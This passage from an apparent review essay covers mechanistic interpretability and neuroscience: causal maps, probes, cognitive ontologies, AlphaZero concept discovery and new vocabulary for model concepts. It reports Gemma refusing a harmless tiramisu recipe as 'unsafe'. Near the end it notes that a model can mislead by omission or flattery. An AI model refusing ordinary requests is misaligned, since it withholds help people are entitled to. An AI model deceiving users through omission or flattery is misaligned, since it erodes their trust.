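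They also used the Pythia language models, with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the right one. With complicated maps, it perfectly fitted untrained Pythia models of every size, which contained only random weights. It could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task.

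The maps did not work for every algorithm. One that begins by copying the first of the four items stayed at about 50 per cent whichever map the researchers used. They suspect that their maps were too simple, because the network still seemed to hold the information the algorithm needs. More encouragingly, a Pythia map had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not appeared in its training. A map that has learned something about the model should also work for new names, so testing them is an easy way to catch one that has only memorised its examples.

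Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the maps to linear ones when there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant information linearly. In the largest Pythia model they tested, linear maps reached high accuracy only as the model learned the task, as a good test should, while the complicated maps were nearly perfect throughout. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't give a formal reason to prefer linear maps, and even these sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself. Other researchers have found evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss.

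Researchers had the same argument about probes, simple programs trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many probes seemed to get more information from random representations than from trained ones. A powerful enough probe can itself supply the knowledge, like the mind-reader in Goedecke's example who knew German. Testing the same method on a random network is therefore a sensible precaution, though a linear map that passes this test may still identify the wrong algorithm.

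### Two explanations that both pass

Restricting the maps does not guarantee a single explanation. Maxime Méloux and others (2025), cited by Sutter and colleagues, showed that many different algorithms can fit the same network.

The layer with three units for *a*, *b* and *c* is a simple example. This network keeps the three numbers separate and adds them all in one step, but the test seemed to show that it adds *a* and *b* first. A second researcher thinks that it adds *b* and *c* first, so she describes the layer by *a*, *b* + *c* and *b* − *c*. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, these values are 1, 5 and −1. She replaces the 5 with 12 from the other run and converts back, so the units now hold 1, 5.5 and 6.5. The network outputs 13, as her algorithm predicts. Both researchers used linear maps, and both would score 100 per cent on every pair of inputs.

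In such a small network, researchers can tell which algorithm it uses by looking at the weights. In a large one, they seldom can, and they may not have thought of the other algorithm. A high score for one algorithm is then a reason to reject algorithms that score badly, but not untested ones.

The classification objection therefore still applies in a weaker form. Before the researcher could test whether the network adds *a* and *b* first, she had to think of that idea herself. But unlike the phrenologists' organs, her idea could have failed the test, since an output of 9 would have counted against it.

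### From a cause to a role

Two position papers argue that researchers too often stop after finding a component that affects a behaviour. In one of these, *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) say that many studies find such neurons or groups of components without explaining what they do. This criticism applies Jackson's point about damage and speech to components that researchers can switch off precisely.

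Vilas and colleagues recommend explaining a network at four levels, which they adapt from the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio. Their own example is the recall of facts:

| Level | What researchers should describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| problem | what the network has to work out | given "France" and "capital", find "Paris" |
| algorithm | the steps that solve the problem | favour words connected with France, favour words connected with capitals, combine the two and choose the strongest |
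| basic operations | the simple operations that carry out the steps | a memory that returns a value when it receives a key |
| implementation | the components that perform the operations | neurons or attention heads in certain layers |

Causal tracing mainly addresses the last level. Vilas and colleagues think the dispute between Meng's group and Hase's may have come from a wrong description of what the neurons do. They suggest that editing might have had the expected effects if researchers had first worked out the steps of recall and matched them to components. This is only a guess, since ROME changed facts successfully and the failure was in predicting where it would work best. Even a complete account of recall might show that editing can interrupt it at many points.

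Vilas and colleagues are more convincing when they call for severe tests. A test is severe if a false explanation would probably fail it. A successful edit at layer 6 was not a severe test of the claim that layer 6 stored the fact, because edits at nearly every other layer also succeed. Getting a perfect score with an unrestricted map is not a severe test either, because random networks get perfect scores too. They suggest trying methods on systems whose design is already known, as Jonas and Kording did with the microprocessor.

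Their framework still requires researchers to classify functions beforehand. They want the basic operations to come from well-supported theories, and they argue that researchers can't study a network without any theory, because even choosing what to measure requires assumptions. But they expect corrections to go both ways, so discoveries about components can also change the list of operations. They note that scientists had long known which parts of the brain affect speech, but understood these parts better only after someone proposed the steps by which people process speech.

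*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes more finely between kinds of evidence. A component may contain information that the network never uses. If the network does use it, the component is causally relevant, but researchers may not know its causal role, the operation it performs. Even if they know the role of every component, they still have to find out how the components depend on one another.

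Disabling a component can make it look more or less important than it is. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The temporary silencing probably disturbed other parts of the brain that produce the song. When researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components may partly make up for the loss, by different amounts for different inputs. The head could therefore matter a great deal in normal use even though removing it changes little.

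Several interventions together can reveal more than one alone. In one experiment, mice had to remember which movement to make after a short delay, and activity in an area on each side of the brain predicted the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the area on one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Apparently, either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which no single removal would have revealed.

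Hu and colleagues call their proposal a logic, but it is closer to a list of good questions because they do not say how much evidence establishes a causal role or how to choose between two roles that predict the same results. Their most useful advice is to state what operation a component performs and then work out where an intervention should have an effect, what should change, and what should stay the same.

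Suppose researchers remove a direction from a language model, and it stops warning people who have taken too many painkillers. They might call the direction "caution", but it could represent the size of the dose, the danger to the user or an upcoming warning. To find out, they could record the direction's strength when one user has taken twenty tablets, then set it to that strength when another user has taken one. If the direction represents the dose, the model should get the number of tablets wrong when asked. If it represents danger or an upcoming warning, the model should get the number right but still warn the user. The researchers could then give the model a soup recipe, set the direction to the same strength and ask only whether the soup is safe to eat. If the model answers "yes" but adds a warning anyway, "upcoming warning" is a better name for the direction than "danger".

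## Whether the list of psychological concepts should change

Researchers who experiment on a direction they call "caution" may find that "upcoming warning" is a better name for it. But they can choose only among names they have thought of, and all of these may be wrong. Neuroscientists have a similar worry when region after region fails to match memory, attention or fear. They may have measured badly, or the categories may be wrong.

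A cognitive ontology lists the mental kinds that a science of mind recognises and the relations between them. An entry might state that working memory is a kind of memory and that mental arithmetic depends on it. Other sciences have changed their lists in different ways. Naturalists moved whales from the fishes to the mammals, and chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance they had thought burning things release. Sometimes two lists remain in use because they serve different groups, as with the category "weed", which gardeners need but botanists have little use for.

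### Four views of the list

Some neuroscientists keep a familiar category and look for a better way to match it to the brain. When Fedorenko, Kanwisher and their colleagues located language regions separately in each person, the regions looked far more selective than in surveys that averaged across people. The earlier mismatch was therefore a poor reason to give up "language". They make this case only for a few categories, such as language and faces, not for every process in a psychology textbook. Defending the whole list this way would be unsafe, because one can always blame a bad match on the instruments and keep the category. In 1784, for example, Prochaska still expected to find organs for the understanding and the will.

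Other researchers would use brain data to revise the list. In *Functional ontologies for cognition* (2005), Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued that the name of a region's function should cover all the tasks that activate it. One of their examples was an area on the underside of the left temporal lobe that many researchers connected with the look of written words, although it is also active when people name pictures. Price and Friston suggested "sensorimotor integration" instead. This name fits more of the evidence but excludes very little, since most of what we do involves connecting perception with action. A name that broad may not help researchers predict which other tasks will activate the region.

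Poldrack and Yarkoni, in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (2016), wanted psychologists to state their list of concepts explicitly, in a form computers can search, and to test it against the results of thousands of studies. Combe had also called his classification provisional, but he had no such data to correct it with.

One can also keep several lists for different purposes. Williams and colleagues take this view of artificial networks and reject the idea of one true decomposition. A lawyer asking whether a witness remembers a face needs the everyday idea of memory, while a neurologist treating the witness may need to separate recollection from familiarity. Neither has to persuade the other to change. But if two lists lead to different predictions about the same case, their different purposes no longer explain the disagreement.

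Michael Anderson goes further in his book *After Phrenology* (2014). Since the same regions serve so many kinds of task, he doubts that the inherited categories describe what any region does. He would measure how each region responds across many tasks and work out new categories from the measurements. Luiz Pessoa, Loreta Medina and Ester Desfilis argued in 2022 that neuroscientists should stop organising their work around categories like attention and emotion and instead study complex behaviour, such as an animal's escape from a predator, in natural conditions. "Escape" is a category too, and an observer has to decide whether a running animal is fleeing or chasing, but several observers can watch the same animal and compare their answers.

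These views differ mainly on what to conclude from a mismatch between psychological concepts and the brain. If Fodor was right that a category can be useful without matching a single physical kind, "memory" could help explain why a witness picked out the wrong man even if it didn't correspond to any part of the brain. A mismatch is a stronger reason to change the list of concepts if the list is meant to describe how the brain works.

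### Telling mental processes apart by brain activity

In 2010 Agatha Lenartowicz and her colleagues, including Poldrack, used the BrainMap database to test the part of the list that covers cognitive control, the ability to keep to a goal despite habit or distraction. Psychologists divide cognitive control into several processes. Working memory keeps the goal in mind, response selection picks an action, response inhibition holds back a wrong one, and task switching changes from one set of rules to another. The researchers trained a program to identify which process a study was about from the places in the brain where the study reported activity. If two names stand for processes that depend on different parts of the brain, the program should be able to tell their studies apart.

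The program succeeded for some of the processes but not for task switching. Perhaps people have no separate ability to switch tasks, and instead switch by suppressing the old rule and using the new one to select actions. But the program could also have failed because it had too few studies, or because two distinct processes use the same regions at different times. Its successes are ambiguous as well, because it may have been detecting the experimenters' materials, like the model that identified emotions.

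### Categories from 18,155 articles

Lenartowicz and colleagues started with a list and asked which entries survived. In 2021 Beam, Potts and colleagues, in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology*, tried to derive a new list from 18,155 published brain-imaging articles. Poldrack was again one of the researchers. They worked in four steps:

1. **Words.** They collected 1,683 words and phrases for mental functions and tasks, and recorded which ones each article used.
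2. **Places.** They took 605,292 coordinates of brain activity from the articles and assigned them to 118 brain structures.
3. **Circuits.** They measured how strongly each word went with each structure, then grouped structures that went with similar words. They repeated this for every number of groups from 2 to 50.
4. **Names.** For each group they chose between 5 and 25 words that best predicted activity there and that the activity best predicted. They named the group after the word that occurred most often with the others.

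For the third step they used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word *w* and a structure *s* occur in the same article with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*w*, *s*) = log [P(*w*, *s*) / (P(*w*) × P(*s*))]

Suppose that, out of 10,000 articles, 100 mention a "face identification task" and 500 report activity in the left amygdala. If the two were unrelated, about 5 articles would have both. If 40 articles have both, the ratio of observed to expected articles is 8, which is a strong association even though the phrase is rare.

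With six groups, the procedure's categories included memory, reward, cognition, vision and manipulation (handling things). The "memory" group also contained words for emotions. With eight groups, this group split into a memory group centred on the hippocampus and an emotion group centred on the amygdala. With 22, memory divided further, for instance into recall and encoding. Beam and colleagues write that no set of categories is optimal and that a grouping's usefulness depends on context, which puts them close to those who would keep several lists.

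The researchers compared their six categories with two lists drawn up by experts. The Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) describe mental illness in terms of basic systems such as responses to reward. The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual (DSM) classifies psychiatric disorders by their symptoms. In one test, programs used the words of an article to predict which brain structures it would report as active. The researchers had set aside 1,816 articles for such tests. They scored each program by how often it rated an article that reported the activity above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

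The new categories scored between 0.020 and 0.049 higher than RDoC, and between 0.055 and 0.091 higher than the DSM. If a program using RDoC ordered 60 out of 100 pairs of articles correctly, one using the new categories would order between 62 and 65 correctly. The improvement is real but small. When the researchers used neural networks to predict words from activity, they found no difference between the lists at the strictest level of confidence, although the new list did better at looser ones. The DSM was also a weak comparison, because it is meant to classify illnesses, not the functions of healthy brains.

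Later work supports the same conclusion. In an analysis of 84 brain activity maps from 19 studies with 6,192 participants, a model fitted the data better when it divided RDoC's cognitive systems and added a factor common to all tasks. *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models Reveals Reproducible Brain-wide Motifs* reports that categories derived from individuals' scans also described their brain organisation better than RDoC did.

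### Whether the data chose the categories

Todd and Bowman would have asked where the 1,683 words came from. Beam and colleagues took them from public sources, including BrainMap's classification, the Cognitive Atlas (a database of mental processes), and RDoC, one of the lists they were testing. The procedure could regroup these words, but it could not find a category that nobody had named.

The researchers' choices also favoured familiar names. The 25 words most strongly associated with the left amygdala by pointwise mutual information each occurred in at most 0.2 per cent of the articles. To name groups, they therefore switched to a measure that gives more weight to common words. This measure linked the amygdala's group to "fear", "emotion" and "memory", which occurred in about 11, 18 and 18 per cent of articles. This switch makes the categories easier to recognise, partly because they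 are the ones neuroscientists already write about.

The words in an article also depend partly on the activity it reports. A researcher who finds activity in the amygdala may write about fear because earlier researchers did. A program that learns this association from some articles will confirm it in others, even if the people in the scanner were not afraid. If enough neuroscientists had inferred love from activity in the insula, as Lindstrom did when he wrote about iPhones, the program might have associated the word "love" with the insula.

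However, the brain activity coordinates made the categories less like the experts' lists. When the researchers repeated the procedure with words alone, the categories resembled RDoC and the DSM more closely. In the framework that included brain activity, for example, RDoC's domain of social processes was related to both memory and vision, so Beam and colleagues suggested that RDoC might need to divide it. Experimenters could follow this up by checking whether people who have trouble recognising faces also have trouble remembering what their friends have told them.

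Researchers can rely less on words by grouping maps of activity directly. But they still have to give people tasks in the scanner, and psychologists designed nearly all of those tasks. If no task requires a certain process, or every task requires it equally, no grouping of the maps will reveal it. These methods therefore only partly escape the classification objection. They have to start from an earlier classification, but the categories they produce can differ from it, and the differences come partly from the brain.

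### Chess concepts that had no name

Artificial networks may offer a better chance of finding categories that nobody has named, because some networks learn without human descriptions. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and it searches through possible continuations.

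In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found "many strong correspondences" between AlphaZero's representations and human chess concepts, even though AlphaZero was trained without human games. But a search for human concepts cannot find any others. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have.

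They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. One version was 75 Elo points stronger, enough to score about 61 per cent against the other, so these positions were likely to involve something that AlphaZero had learned late. For each one they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations such that

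*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen continuation and *z*⁻ for those along a worse one. Where a plan seemed to avoid something, they reversed the sign. They preferred directions that used few of the network's units.

Many such directions fitted only one position or represented ideas people already had, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions exemplifying a direction, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They discarded the direction if this training helped no more than training on random positions. This test, together with the requirement that the early version not already know the concept, removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then discarded 27.1 per cent of the remaining directions because they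 could not reconstruct them more accurately from AlphaZero's own games than from grandmasters' games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of chess, tried to solve puzzles that illustrated the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
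|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before and 47 per cent after. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they suggest, though it is still unlikely to be only chance.

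In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which tempted the opponent to drive it away with a pawn. The bishop then went back to the square the grandmaster had chosen, but the pawn's move had left a weakness near the opposing king, which later allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for a bishop and a knight. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit it is not immediately clear what the examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the second four.

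A grandmaster who studied AlphaZero's solutions may have learned the concept without being able to name it, or may only have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues recognise this possibility but think top players are less prone to it because they search for unusual ideas all the time. In the experiment with an early version of AlphaZero, they controlled for this by also training it on random positions, but they had no such control for the grandmasters. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test, although there are few world champions to recruit.

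The final scores may also understate what the players learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose another, which counted as a mistake. It also describes a player who found the right move for a concept before the lesson but not in a later puzzle. AlphaZero's move in that puzzle gained space instead of winning back a pawn, and the player rejected it because he thought the opponent could keep the extra pawn.

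The case that these concepts came from the network is stronger than it is for most. The researchers chose to look for straight directions, and for ones that separated good plans from bad, but they did not supply a list of ideas, and they tested the results without naming them. Such testing was possible in chess because AlphaZero's judgement of a move is a good standard of correctness. A new category for describing moods or motives would have no such standard.

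### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues avoided language by teaching with examples, but they note that a truly new concept may need a new term. Been Kim, who took part in that work, argues for new terms in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025). The paper starts from the premise that people and machines divide the world up differently. If researchers call a unit a "sentiment neuron", readers will assume that it tracks what they mean by sentiment. A made-up word would remind readers that they still have to find out what the unit tracks.

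Hewitt and colleagues accept that we may be able to describe anything new with existing words if we use enough of them. They defend new words by asking us to imagine having to describe a house each time instead of saying "house". We would also lose compounds such as "houseboat" and "courthouse". A useful word has to be general enough to come up often and specific enough to inform the listener.

The researchers also show how to teach a language model a new word. They add a token to the model's vocabulary, use it in ordinary sentences, and adjust only the numbers that represent the token until the model is more likely to give the responses they want. The model therefore behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

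Researchers trained new words for Gemma, a language model from Google. When they asked it to ensure that an answer had a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words, it never complied in their test. It complied much more often when they replaced "ensure" with a word trained for that purpose. They trained another word to make responses more varied, then had Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Ten random guesses would include the right number 69 per cent of the time. Gemma almost always guessed 5 or 7, so even a hundred guesses found the number only about 20 per cent of the time. With the new word, it found the number much more often.

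Both experiments taught Gemma something people already had words for. A third started from Gemma's own judgments. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each request, and the researchers trained a new word, a version of "good", to produce the kind of answer it scored highly. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not" good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was not good in this sense, it refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. Gemma had often given refusals low scores, so the new word helped to reveal something about its standards. But the researchers had asked it to rate quality, so the concept was close to an ordinary one from the start.

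Phrenologists also coined words, such as "philoprogenitiveness" and "adhesiveness". These had few everyday associations, but Jeffrey still complained that nobody could tell them apart. A new word keeps a researcher from assuming too much about a component, but testing it would still require a way to tell when the component is at work and a prediction that could turn out false, just as it would for "caution" or "desperate".

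### Whether different systems arrive at the same concepts

We might need few new words if intelligent systems tend to reach the same concepts. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a version of this view, that machines will become more like us as they get larger and learn from more data. They reply that people still cannot make sense of some inputs that fool machines, such as a meaningless word in a prompt that completely changes the response. They also expect the gap between machines and people to widen again as machines surpass us, because machines will be able to do things we do not yet know how to do.

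The best-known argument for convergence is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues. Models that learn from pictures and models that learn from text receive different data, but the data come from the same world. The more tasks a model has to perform well, the fewer representations of the world will work for all of them. Capable models should therefore come to represent the world in similar ways.

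Huh and colleagues tested this with captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the other pictures that a vision model treated as most similar, and for its caption, the other captions that a language model treated as most similar. They then measured how many of these neighbours matched. Better language models agreed more with vision models, as the hypothesis predicts, but the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means that all the neighbours match. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement hidden by noise or weak agreement with a great deal left to explain. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues found further support by translating between the representations of different text models without any matched examples. This would have been unlikely to work if the models had little in common.

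These tests compare which things a model represents as similar, which does not settle how to sort those things into concepts. Two maps of a city can show the same distances but place the district borders differently. Similarly, two models could share the ring of weekdays that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama, and researchers could still divide it into different features. Similarity between models also does not show that either resembles people, and any resemblance to people may come from training on human writing.

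AlphaZero is better evidence on this last point because it had no human games to copy. Some of its agreement with people may come from the rules of chess, which make it hard to play well without some sense of what each piece is worth. The two studies of AlphaZero are compatible, since its concepts may overlap with ours where the rules leave little choice and diverge where human players rely on habits such as keeping the king safe and not giving up the queen.

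### Whether people could understand the explanation

Even if researchers were willing to learn new concepts, some networks might be beyond human understanding. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture instead that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise (perform well on new data). They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that without it, the attempt to explain networks by their internal mechanisms is hopeless.

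They have some reason for optimism. In their account, understanding is closely related to compression. Someone who knows a pendulum's equation and where it started does not need a table of its positions. A network that has only memorised its training data need not have picked up regularities like this, but one that does well on new data must have, so there is something in it for an explanation to describe. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps, and not only its outputs, match the network's own.

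But a description can be much shorter than the data and still be too long for anyone to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a compressed file is usually no easier to understand than the original, and that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of unreliable shortcuts. The regularities a network has learned might be numerous, entangled and unlike anything people have studied. Generalisation therefore makes an explanation possible in principle but does not guarantee one that people can use.

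In AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott write that the existence of "specific, human-graspable processes" behind a model's reasoning is only an assumption, and they doubt it is true. People cannot fully explain even their own choices, such as why they took one parking space over the one beside it. A large model's weights fill terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, we would probably not have needed such a large model. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

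This is a good argument against expecting a short and complete explanation, but it is weaker against partial ones. A two-sentence description of an induction head is enough to predict correctly what the head will do with a string of random letters, though it leaves the rest of the model unexplained. Explanations can also be long. Medical students spend years learning how the body works, and each year builds on the last. The grandmasters may have learned from a few puzzles per concept because they already knew so much chess, and the same puzzles would probably have taught a beginner nothing. Whether people can understand a network may therefore depend on who they are and how much they have studied.

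Hendrycks and Hiscott would start with higher-level patterns, spread across many units, that correspond to characteristics such as honesty, and would strengthen or suppress these without tracing every mechanism. This may be more practical, but it makes the choice of categories more important. A model that avoids false statements may still mislead people by leaving things out or by telling them what they want to hear. Researchers who look for a single "honesty" pattern have to decide whether avoiding falsehoods, misleading omissions and flattery is one characteristic or three. If they decide wrongly, a model they have made more honest in one way may still deceive people in another.
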